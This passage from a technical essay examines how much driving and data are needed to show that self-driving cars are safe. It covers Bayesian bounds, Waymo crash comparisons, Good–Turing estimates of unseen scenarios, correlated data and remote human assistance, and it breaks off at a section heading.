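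The requirement is so large because deaths change the worst prior. It now places the 90 per cent at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, where even one death would be almost impossible, so each death is strong evidence against the car being good. By the same formula, a single death raises the distance needed for the original claim from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. These figures are sensitive to the assumed floor. Raising it to 10⁻¹² would cut the 79 billion miles to about 45 billion, although nobody could tell the two floors apart in a real car. Zhao and colleagues defend the result on public safety grounds, because it excludes any hidden optimism. The result is better read as a limit on what an assessor with so few stated beliefs can claim than as an estimate of how much driving a regulator should demand.

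It is also hard to be conservative. No single prior is the worst for every purpose, because the one that minimises confidence in a bound is not the one that maximises the expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who uses one in place of the other gets answers that are too optimistic. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found a similar problem with data when they studied a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a log may record only that it failed, not which way. They showed that assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can still become dangerously overconfident.

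### New versions, new cities and staged deployment

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Simon Burton, then a safety director at Bosch, wrote in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020) that developers would have to start again every time they changed the function or its environment. His example was a target of one collision per 3.85 million kilometres, which requires 11.6 million collision-free kilometres. A team that updates its software every few weeks would never finish. Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out that a fatal crash in testing might also force a redesign, and the earlier data might then no longer apply.

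Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor carry over some of the evidence from one version of a system to the next. Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the developer releases version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, Zhao and colleagues' method requires no further driving to support the claim that B matches human drivers. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, B needs about 19 million miles of its own. If the assessor is 80 per cent sure, B needs about 170 million, more than A needed. The same figures apply to an unchanged car that moves to a new city.

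More failure-free driving by A can even increase how much B needs. In the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs, A is nearly perfect and B is barely unacceptable. A very long clean record makes it more plausible that A is nearly perfect, so the small initial doubt about B matters more. This result is mathematically correct but a poor guide to practice, since few engineers would trust an update less because the previous version had done well. It does show that "probably no worse" is weak evidence when the failure rate in question is one in a hundred million.

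Developers can also expand deployment in stages rather than prove everything before release, an approach Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping". As Salako and Muhammad describe it, the assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference to find a lower bound on the probability that the next, finite period of operation will be failure-free. The developer keeps the early stages small, and each failure-free stage raises the bound for the next one.

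Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a car will practically never kill anybody, and knows nothing about its failure rate if that belief is wrong. Before any driving, the probability that the first stage will pass without a death is only guaranteed to be at least 90 per cent, since a bad car could be extremely bad. After some driving without a death, an extremely bad car is no longer plausible, and the worst case is a car just safe enough to have got this far. If the next stage is as long as all the driving to date, the probability that it will pass without a death is at least 97.4 per cent. If it is a tenth as long, the probability is at least 99.6 per cent.

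These limits hold however short the record is, so staging is feasible where the zero-failure bound is not, but they support much weaker claims. A developer with a million failure-free miles can justify another 100,000 but cannot claim to match human drivers. The first stage has no earlier record to rely on, so the developer has to limit the harm in other ways, such as using few cars and putting a safety driver in each. Adding stages does not remove the original 10 per cent doubt, but it means that a bad car will probably cause its first death while the fleet is still small.

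### What fleets have shown by late 2026

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their RAND report, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) gave a total of just over 220 million three months earlier, so the fleet is adding about 50 million miles a quarter and must have passed 275 million in July. The report was right that developers could not drive this far before release, and Waymo covered most of the distance while running a taxi service.

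Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. It adjusts the human rates to reflect where in each city its cars drive most. The counts below follow from its published rates and differences, except the human figure for fatal crashes, which comes from a separate study discussed later.

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers over 271 million miles | Waymo |
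|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 |
| Serious injury or worse | about 58 | about 3 |
| Death | about 6 | no separate count published |

The difference in injury crashes is far too large to be due to chance. The result for serious injuries is also firm, even though it is based on about three crashes. A 95 per cent interval around a count of three extends to about nine, which would still be 85 per cent below the human figure. Showing that a rate is well below a limit takes much less data than measuring it precisely.

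Independent researchers reached the same conclusion from less driving. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used the crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator. Many of these describe incidents that no ordinary driver would report, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that only 22 per cent would normally have reached the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, which is 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had (95 per cent interval: 60 to 75 per cent).

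*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's own researchers. The first found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and the second confirmed large reductions over 56.7 million, especially at intersections. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

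Injuries fell partly because almost half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody in them. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the company's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. Empty cars cannot explain most of the reduction, because airbag deployments, which do not depend on who is in the car, fell by the same 82 per cent as injury crashes.

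#### Outcomes that are still too rare

It is still unclear whether driverless cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among driverless cars up to the end of 2024. But human drivers on the same streets were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about one in the 50 million miles Waymo drove. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have had no fatal crashes over that distance about a third of the time.

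At the same rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, so Waymo could show a statistically significant reduction if its cars had been involved in no more than one. The company says it has not yet driven enough for a significant result on deaths, which it includes in its "serious injury or worse" category and does not report separately. That category contains roughly three crashes, which makes a higher death rate than that of human drivers unlikely but does not measure how much lower the rate is.

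When the data are divided by place or type of crash, the counts again become too small to support firm conclusions, even for less severe crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, against 13 expected, which is not a significant difference. In the IIHS study, they had slightly more crashes with cyclists per mile than human drivers' cars, but that estimate is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from 62 per cent fewer to 3.7 times as many. Waymo's larger dataset now shows 86 per cent fewer injury crashes with cyclists. None of these counts include kinds of event that have not yet happened to the fleet.

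Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a failure rate for other companies. Fifty crashes could be an excellent or a terrible record, depending on the distance driven. Teoh and colleagues recommend that the regulator require monthly mileage for each location.

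#### Evidence that arrives after release

Waymo describes its crash comparison as a check made after deployment. It decides whether to release new software by other means, including simulation and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. The comparison also combines all the software and hardware versions that have operated without a human driver, because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. The result is an average over different systems, weighted toward recent ones because the fleet has grown.

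Suppose that one version stays in service for three months and drives 50 million miles. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so the zero-failure bound requires about 14 million miles, or roughly four weeks of driving, to compare the version with them. But even the full 50 million miles is too few to show whether the version is worse than the one before. At Waymo's average rate, a version would have about 0.5 serious-injury crashes over that distance, on average. A version twice as dangerous would average about one, and would have none a third of the time.

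## Many rare events with a large combined probability

A sample from a heavy-tailed distribution can still be i.i.d., but the heavy tail affects what a tester can infer from it. A large random sample contains nearly everything the car will meet next if a few thousand kinds of situation make up practically all driving. But if rare kinds together make up a substantial share of driving, a sample of the same size misses much of that share.

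The definition of a heavy tail describes how quickly the probabilities fall, not what they add up to. A heavy tail could have a combined probability of one in a trillion, and a hundred thousand kinds of event, all equally rare, could have a large combined probability without forming a heavy tail. Abrecht and colleagues write that probabilities in a heavy tail are not exponentially bounded and "thus cannot be neglected", but that conclusion does not follow from the definition.

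Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives an example of how much a random sample can miss. The example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. The frequencies in many image and text collections resemble this pattern. Feldman calculates that if there are 50,000 kinds and a developer draws 50,000 examples, about 17 per cent of the examples will be the only one of their kind in the sample. About 37,000 kinds will be absent, and the next draw has about a 17 per cent chance of being one of them. Feldman also notes that a single example isn't enough to tell whether its kind is moderately rare, and so worth preparing for, or so rare that it will almost never appear again.

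### Two cars with the same rate of surprises

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, applied this reasoning to road testing. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk to a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) supposed that a car meets an unsafe "surprise", a situation its developers had not thought of, once every million miles. The developers drive it for a billion miles, nearly four times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by mid-2026, and repair the software after each surprise. Whether this makes the car safer depends on how many kinds of surprise there are.

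| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds that appear in the test | almost certainly all | about 1 per cent |
| Average distance between surprises after repairs | no known limit, if every repair works | 1.01 million miles |

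If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each appears about ten times in a billion miles of testing, and the chance that the test misses any of them is under half a per cent. If there are 100,000 kinds, the same test and about a thousand successful repairs reduce the car's rate of surprises by only 1 per cent. Halving the rate would take about 69 billion miles. Both cars have the same failure rate before the repairs, so bounding or measuring that rate does not distinguish them.

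Real distributions probably lie between these extremes. If each kind is half as probable as the one before, the missing mass after n random draws is about 1.4/n, so doubling the test halves it. If the probabilities fall as the inverse square of the rank, the missing mass is about 0.7/√n, and halving it takes four times as much testing. After a million draws, the chance that the next draw is of a new kind is about one in 700,000 in the first case and one in 1,400 in the second. Koopman warns in the blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety through a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

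Koopman argues that other kinds of testing do not solve this problem, because engineers using a test track or simulator can stage only situations they have already imagined. Road testing does reveal situations nobody imagined, but slowly.

### Estimating the missing mass

A developer can estimate the combined probability of the kinds of event missing from a sample without knowing how many kinds there are. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while working to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

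Suppose a test car records ten unexpected objects in the road: four plastic bags, three dogs, a ladder, a mattress and a shopping trolley. Set each record aside in turn and check whether its kind appears among the other nine. The bags and dogs always have a match, but the ladder, the mattress and the trolley do not. In three cases out of ten, then, the object set aside would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is therefore 30 per cent:

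missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

The general argument is short. A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n independent draws with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the expected value of the estimate:

E[estimate] = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

A kind with probability p is absent from n − 1 draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the same sum is the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws. The estimate is therefore correct on average for a sample one draw smaller, whatever the distribution. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) cites a proof that the estimate's bias for the full sample of n draws is at most 1/n.

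The estimate differs greatly between Koopman's two cars. The log of the car with 100 kinds of surprise would contain almost no kinds that occurred only once, while the log of the car with 100,000 kinds would contain about 990. Dividing 990 by a billion miles gives one new surprise every 1.01 million miles. This is Koopman's figure for the car after repairs, and a developer could calculate it from the log before making any repairs.

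#### How accurate the estimate is

Rajaraman and colleagues show that the mean squared error of the estimate can be as large as about 0.61/n, and that no other method can guarantee less than 0.25/n. The worst-case root-mean-square error is therefore about 0.78/√n, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ after a billion draws. If a tester wants to check that the missing mass is below 10⁻⁷, this error is 250 times the threshold, and reducing it to 10⁻⁷ would take about 6 × 10¹³ draws.

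The worst case arises when there are slightly more kinds than draws and all are equally common, so that 43 per cent of the draws are singletons (the only one of their kind in the sample). A system anywhere near a target of 10⁻⁷ would have far fewer. For such data, the formula of Rajaraman and colleagues gives

typical error ≈ √(singletons + 2 × kinds seen twice) / n

Suppose the true missing mass is 10⁻⁷ and a billion draws produce 100 singletons and 50 kinds seen twice. The typical error is then about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, or 14 per cent of the missing mass. Measuring any other event with a probability of 10⁻⁷ would take about as many draws, which is a large number but far fewer than 10¹³. With fewer than ten million draws, even one singleton puts the estimate above the target.

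The proportional accuracy of the Good–Turing estimate depends on the tail. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no method can guarantee a small proportional error for every distribution, however large the sample. Their proof uses pairs of light-tailed distributions that can produce identical samples although one has a missing mass 40 per cent larger than the other. For power-law tails, the Good–Turing estimate does achieve a small proportional error when the sample is large enough. The difference lies in the number of kinds seen exactly once. If each kind is half as probable as the one before, the expected number stays at about 1.4 however long the test, which is too few for a reliable proportion. If probabilities fall as the inverse square of the rank, a million draws produce about 700. Missing mass is therefore harder to estimate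 proportionally for light tails, though it is usually smaller than for heavy ones.

Newer estimators mainly reduce Good–Turing's bias, which was already small. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes an estimator whose bias shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, and reports that it was less biased than Good–Turing for every distribution in its experiments. But Good–Turing's bias after n draws is at most 1/n, which is a billionth after a billion draws, and random error matters much more.

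Bounding the probability of each unseen kind of event separately does not help either. If a kind has not appeared in n draws, its probability is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, by the zero-failure bound. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds, each unseen kind has a probability far below that limit, but together they still cause a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

The missing mass over all kinds of input also differs from the failure rate, because a network may correctly classify a kind of input it has never seen, as Abrecht and colleagues note, and many failures do no harm. If one input in 10,000 is of an unseen kind and the car handles all but one in a thousand of those safely, the resulting failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per input. Estimating the missing mass gives only the first of these two fractions. Developers need both to show that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable,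 as ISO 21448 requires.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) applies the same estimate to facts in language models' training data, such as what somebody ate for lunch on a given day. The share of these facts that appear only once indicates how many others the model has never seen and cannot infer.

### When to stop collecting scenarios

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, turn the question of missing kinds into a rule for when to stop collecting data. They treat it as a coupon collector's problem, like that of a child who buys packets of football pictures until the album is full. The procedure has four steps:

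1. Sort the recorded driving into scenario types, such as lane changes and cut-ins, and count how often each occurs.
2. Add one hypothetical type that nobody has discovered, choose a probability for it, and scale the others down to make room.
3. Simulate random draws to find the number S that produces every type at least once with, say, 95 per cent probability.
4. If the recordings already contain more than S scenarios and the hypothetical type has not turned up, conclude that no type at least that probable is missing.

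For an undiscovered type with a probability of 10⁻⁴, S is about 30,000 scenarios at 95 per cent and about 46,000 at 99 per cent. These figures hardly change whether there are 6, 15 or 45 known types, provided the undiscovered type is much rarer than the rest. The calculation is then the same as the zero-failure bound, except that the event is the appearance of a new type instead of a failure.

The required number of scenarios, S, rises when other types are nearly as rare. In one artificial distribution for city driving, fifteen of the thirty known types had probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005, and S rose to 47,876. Several undiscovered types would also raise S, but the calculation includes only one. Finding all of 100 undiscovered types, each with a probability of 10⁻⁴, would take about 76,000 scenarios. The correction is modest because S grows only with the logarithm of the number of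 types.

The stopping rule gives some protection against a long tail because it applies to every known type. A type recorded once in R scenarios has an estimated probability of 1/R, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again requires about 3R draws. A developer who follows the procedure therefore cannot stop while any type in the catalogue has been seen only once. Good–Turing also treats such types as a sign that others are missing, but it estimates the combined probability of the missing types, while the rule only judges whether the catalogue is complete. A developer could also fix the catalogue and then collect 30,000 fresh random scenarios. If all of them fit the catalogue, the combined probability of all types outside it is below 10⁻⁴ with 95 per cent confidence, however many such types there are.

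Both versions require independent draws from the roads where the car will drive. Hauer and colleagues state this assumption and warn that more recordings from flat country are unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of mountains. They also find it hard to choose the probability of the hypothetical type in advance. The test also depends on how the data are sorted into types. One of their distributions draws on earlier work in which researchers defined six types by hand and assigned all the data to them. No new type can appear under such a scheme, so a developer could pass the test because unusual scenarios had no category of their own.

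### Blind-spot mass

A single example of a situation may be too few to train or test a system on. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore extend the missing mass to include kinds that appear in the data fewer than τ times:

B(τ) = Σ P(x) · [1 if x appears fewer than τ times in the sample, otherwise 0]

With τ = 1, this is the ordinary missing mass. Pal and colleagues estimated it for motion data from wearable sensors and for hospital admissions. With τ = 5, they obtained 94.9 per cent for both datasets. They conclude that poor coverage of this kind is a general property of deployed machine learning.

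The hospital figure comes from 275 admissions, sorted by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. In a sample that size, a diagnosis has to account for nearly 2 per cent of admissions to reach five cases. Of the 275 admissions, 261 had a diagnosis that occurred four times or fewer, and the other 14 had at most two different diagnoses among them. The figure is high because the sample is small and diagnoses are varied. A hospital with a hundred thousand records would get a much lower figure from the same codes. The admissions also aren't independent, because they come from PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV Clinical Database Demo 2.2*, which covers only 100 patients.

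Pal and colleagues present the method as a Good–Turing estimate, but they computed their results by substituting observed frequencies for the true probabilities, which gives any diagnosis that never appeared a probability of zero. For τ = 1, the estimated blind-spot mass is therefore always zero, which is the error that Good and Turing set out to correct. For τ = 5, the substitution makes little difference. It gives the share of records whose kind appears at most four times, whereas a Good–Turing estimate would give the share whose kind appears at most five times, so the published figure is, if anything, slightly low.

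How finely the data are categorised matters far more. The wearable dataset contains 1,674 short stretches of movement. If they are sorted into the dataset's 12 activities, such as walking or climbing stairs, at most 3 per cent of them could belong to an activity with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues reached 95 per cent by further dividing the activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, which must have produced at least about 400 categories. Since the same data can give 3 or 95 per cent, the match with the hospital figure is weak evidence of a general law.

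They also derive what they call a ceiling on accuracy:

accuracy = (1 − B) · (accuracy on well-covered kinds) + B · (accuracy on the rest)

This is true by definition, but it limits accuracy only if the model does badly on the poorly covered inputs. Suppose B, the combined probability of those inputs, is 95 per cent and the model is right on 90 per cent of random inputs. It must then be right on at least 89 per cent of the poorly covered ones. The measure is more useful for deciding where to collect data next, because it shows which poorly covered kinds of input are most probable. Pal and colleagues also propose a version that weights each kind by the harm a failure would cause.

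### What should count as one kind

The Good–Turing estimate and the stopping rule depend on the categories just as much. If every video frame is its own category, the estimated missing mass is always 100 per cent. If "pedestrian near a stop sign" is one category, it soon disappears from the list of rare cases, although it can include situations that call for opposite behaviour. Koopman's example is a person holding the pole of a stop sign. The car should stop, let the person cross and drive on if the pole is fixed in the ground, but if the person is a construction worker with a portable sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round.

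For a developer who finds and fixes failures, a natural definition is that two situations are of the same kind if one repair fixes both. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) base a development strategy on this idea in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*. They describe an automated car that crashed into a parked fire engine in 2023 and a parked school bus in 2025. They suspect that its developers had repaired its response to fire engines but not to public service vehicles in general.

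In the model, each round of testing reveals one of M equally likely failures at random. If the developer repairs failures one at a time, with a success rate of q, removing them all takes an average of (M/q)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) rounds. If each successful repair removes a whole group of failures, M in the formula becomes the number of groups. With 1,000 failures and a success rate of 50 per cent, single repairs take about 15,000 rounds. Group repairs take about 2,100 rounds with groups of ten and a success rate of 25 per cent. The advantage disappears if the failures have little in common or if group repairs hardly ever work.

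If the 100,000 kinds of surprise in Koopman's example fell into 100 groups of 1,000, and one repair fixed a whole group, each group would turn up every 100 million miles and a billion miles of testing would be enough. But nobody has shown that real surprises fall into such groups or that developers can reliably make such broad repairs. Koopman has doubts about even much simpler repairs, and cites a March 2026 *Wired* article about a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that faulty behavior is harder to remove from a car in which one network handles everything from camera image to steering.

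### Whether the shape of the tail matters

Koopman's argument implies that developers need to know how the probability of surprises is divided among different kinds of surprise. Liu and Feng disagree in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), writing that whether the distribution of safety-critical events has a long tail "is not essential". They attribute the difficulty to the rarity of such events and the vast number of variables in driving, which together mean that most data contain very little information about danger. An earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), calls this combination the root cause of the "long-tail challenge". For perception, Liu and Feng say that ordinary cases can outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, whereas the usual methods for unbalanced data handle ratios below about a thousand to one.

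They support the argument with a theorem about training. A network learns by adjusting its parameters along a gradient, which developers estimate by averaging over n training examples. Let Y be what one example contributes to one component of the gradient, A the set of ordinary examples and B the set of safety-critical ones. Liu and Feng compare the usual average of Y with an average in which the contribution of every ordinary example is set to zero. They assume that

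E[Y · 1_A] = 0 and E[Y² · 1_B] = E[Y²] · P(B)

where 1_A equals 1 for examples in A and 0 otherwise, and 1_B does the same for B. It follows that both averages are correct in expectation, but

variance of the usual average ≥ (variance of the critical-only average) / P(B)

If one example in a million is critical, the usual average has at least a million times the variance of the critical-only average. Liu and Feng say that the variance can grow exponentially with rarity, but they measure rarity as −log₁₀ P(B), so the growth is by a factor of 1/P(B). If the typical size of Y stays the same while critical events become rarer, the absolute variance of the usual average hardly changes, but the signal it should detect shrinks. Reaching a given relative precision then takes a number of examples proportional to 1/P(B)² with the usual average and to 1/P(B) with the critical-only one.

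Under the first assumption, ordinary examples add only noise to the gradient. This is plausible for Liu and Feng's task, training simulated traffic to provoke a car into failing, because uneventful driving doesn't show how to do that. It is much less plausible for a pedestrian detector, which learns most of what it knows from ordinary street scenes. Under the second assumption, the squared gradients of critical examples have the same average size as those of other examples. Liu and Feng expect this to hold roughly at the start of training, when the parameters are random. Later, a network that already handles ordinary scenes well should get small gradients from them, and the disadvantage of the usual average should shrink. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly.

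The theorem contains only the total probability of critical events, which is the same for both of Koopman's cars, so it does not show that the tail's shape is unimportant. It also leaves out the number of variables in the driving environment, although high dimensionality is half of the diagnosis. Liu and Feng are right about the difficulty of learning from rare events or measuring their rate, because that difficulty depends on how often the events happen in total. But Koopman asks how much safer a car becomes when its developers fix the problems they have seen, and the total probability is not enough to answer that.

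Koopman's argument applies more widely than the label "heavy tail" suggests. His two distributions are both flat, with all kinds of surprise equally likely, and differ only in how many kinds there are. Finding and fixing surprises fails whenever most of the probability of surprise comes from kinds that each occur less than once per test on average. A power law is one way for this to happen.

Whether real driving has many rare events with a large combined probability is an empirical question. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide that introduces the idea. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest recent evidence. It reports that a power law describes the random variation in how both people and automated cars drive, especially at the extremes. This result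 concerns the size of deviations in behaviour, not the number of different surprises. A company could help answer the question by counting how many of the surprises in its logs have occurred only once. Neither Koopman nor Liu and Feng give this count.

### Remote human assistance

By 2026, Koopman no longer expected developers to cover the whole tail. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, including new combinations of familiar things, and considers the number of such cases practically infinite. Developers need to catch only enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable, but he thinks even this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. In the meantime, robotaxi companies rely on remote human assistants, whom the software contacts when its confidence is low, for instance about whether a traffic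 light is red. Koopman regards these assistants as essential to safety, although company executives describe their role as advisory.

Remote assistance changes what the car has to be good at. It no longer needs the right response to every surprise, only the ability to recognise that something is wrong and stay safe until help arrives. Koopman lists four conditions for this to work:

- The car has to know when to ask, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.
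- The assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened before the call, such as whether a person lying on the ground tripped or was hit by the car.
- There has to be enough time, possibly tens of seconds or more, and the assistant needs enough control over the car to resolve the problem.
- The assistant has to be right, because a car that cannot tell the colour of a light cannot correct a person who gets it wrong.

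The probabilities of meeting these conditions multiply. Suppose a car meets a surprise every million miles, requests help in time for 90 per cent of them, and gets an adequate response to 95 per cent of its requests. About one surprise in seven still goes wrong, or one every 6.9 million miles. To reduce that to one every 100 million miles, the car would have to get timely, adequate help in 99 per cent of cases.

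A developer can test the chain of asking for and receiving assistance even if the tail is inexhaustible, unlike a repair to one kind of surprise. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, the thousand or so surprises in a billion miles are nearly all different, and they are a random sample of those still to come. If assistance works in 99 per cent of them, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.3 percentage points. The developer must also find the cases in which the car should have asked for assistance but did not, which are the hardest to spot in a log.

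Such an average is a poor guide to how many cars might need help at once. Koopman warns that a power cut could disrupt a large share of a city's robotaxis within minutes, and he says companies should also plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before they experience one. Robotaxi services are viable only if each assistant can help many cars, so a company that staffs for the average number of requests will have too few people when a whole fleet needs help at once.

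## Why collected data are rarely independent or identically distributed

Events in driving data tend to cluster, and a power cut that stops a whole fleet at once is an extreme case. The zero-failure bound, the Good–Turing estimate and the rule for when to stop collecting scenarios all assume independent draws from the roads where the car will drive. Real data are usually neither independent nor representative of those roads. Correlation between records makes a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Recording the wrong mix of situations biases its averages, and collecting more data in the same way does not correct the bias.

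### Effective sample size

A camera that saves ten frames a second photographs the same pedestrian dozens of times as the car approaches. If the detector misses her in one frame because her coat matches the wall behind her, it will probably miss her in the next. Salako and Muhammad explain their method with an invented log that shows the same pattern. Their safety monitor makes six consecutive decisions, about a tenth of a second apart, while the distance to the object ahead shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 metres, so all six come from the same approach. At that rate, the 50,000 decisions in their worked example would take less than an hour and a half of driving.

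The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the data in hand. Suppose that n frames come in clips of m frames each, that any two frames from the same clip have a correlation of r in the quantity of interest, and that different clips are independent. Each frame then adds its own variance to the average and also its covariance with the m − 1 other frames in its clip:

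variance of the average = (σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)r]

For independent frames it would be σ²/n, so

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If r = 0.5, a million frames in 1,000 clips of 1,000 frames have an effective sample size of 1,000,000/500.5, or about 2,000 independent frames. Keeping only every tenth frame would leave 100,000 frames with an effective size of about 1,980, so the other 900,000 add the equivalent of only about 18 independent frames. Longer clips would also add little, because the effective size cannot exceed the number of clips divided by r, which here is 2,000. A million frames from 10,000 clips of 100 frames each would have an effective size of about 19,800.

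A driving dataset can have many more frames than another without containing much more information. According to *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), nuScenes and Argoverse 2 each have 1,000 drives, but nuScenes has about 40,000 annotated frames and Argoverse 2 has about 158,000 frames. If the correlation r between frames from the same drive were 0.5 in both datasets, they would be equivalent to 1,951 and 1,987 independent frames. The researchers also divided the roads into squares 60 metres wide and found that Argoverse 2 covers only 1.7 times as many squares as nuScenes, despite having nearly four times as many frames. Many of the frames come from cars waiting or moving slowly near junctions.

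The value of r depends on what the tester measures. For the weather, it is close to 1 within a clip. For failures, it is

r = (λ − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the failure rate per frame and λ is the probability that the detector fails on one frame of a clip, given that it failed on another. When p is tiny, r is practically equal to λ. A failure that affects one frame in a million can therefore still have a correlation of 0.5, if it tends to last for half a clip.

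Clips are rarely independent. Suppose the crew recorded the 1,000 clips over 20 days, 50 clips a day, and frames from different clips on the same day have a correlation of only 0.05 because they share the weather and the route. The effective sample size then falls from 2,000 to about 340. A weak correlation across a large group can reduce the effective sample size more than a strong correlation within a small group.

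#### One software version across a fleet

A thousand cars running the same software will make the same mistake in the same situation. A test of that version can still be valid, because cars that meet independent situations provide independent evidence about its failure rate. The shared software is a problem when a developer uses past versions to predict the next one. A hundred million miles driven by five versions may give a precise failure rate for each, but they provide only five observations of how much versions differ. Shared software also makes the number of failures on a given day more variable, since one unusual storm can affect every car in the city.

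#### When correlation matters less

If the clips themselves are a random sample, correlation within them widens the average's margin of error but does not bias it. The effect is small when clips are short and r is small: a million frames in clips of ten, with r = 0.01, give about as precise an average as 917,000 independent frames. The effect can also be small for serious crashes, because a car that has crashed normally stops, so one trip rarely contains two crashes and λ is close to zero. Treating the miles of a trip as independent therefore does little harm to an estimate of the crash rate, even though the video frames from those miles are almost copies of each other.

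### Places, drivers, sensors and time

Data are not identically distributed when they come from different conditions than the car will meet, or when those conditions change. The nuScenes recordings cover about 5 square kilometres of Boston and Singapore, and Boston supplies 55 per cent of the frames. Argoverse 2 covers 17 square kilometres in six American cities, with Miami and Pittsburgh each supplying 35 per cent of the data. A detector could do well on every street in either collection without being tested on mountain roads or in snow.

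The choice of drivers and hours can have the same effect. Test crews who work day shifts will record few streets at closing time. A safety driver who takes over whenever a situation looks bad also prevents the crew from recording what would have happened next. Salako and Muhammad describe this problem for an automatic monitor. A safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary, so analysts have to simulate what the car would have done without it, and the resulting label is only as accurate as the simulation.

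Abrecht and colleagues add two causes of change over time. Sensors age, which alters the images even if the streets stay the same. New kinds of road user also appear. The paper's example is the electric scooter, which nobody foresaw and which is missing from many detection datasets. A detector trained without scooters would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. That may be harmless if the car only has to avoid the rider, but a planner that uses walking speed to predict the rider's motion could miscalculate when the scooter will reach the crossing.

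Software updates change the system under test, and they can change its inputs too, because other drivers react to how a car drives. For example, they may overtake a more cautious version more often. Salako and Muhammad therefore restrict their results to the period between significant updates or changes of environment.

Abrecht and colleagues recommend using the description of the operational design domain to plan where and when to collect data, but recording on real roads in varied conditions so that details nobody thought to specify can vary at random. The plan still determines how much rain or night driving the dataset contains. Engineers can't later correct for the resulting distortion, as they could for deliberate oversampling of rare situations, because they don't know how large it is.

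### How a slight selection bias outweighs a large dataset

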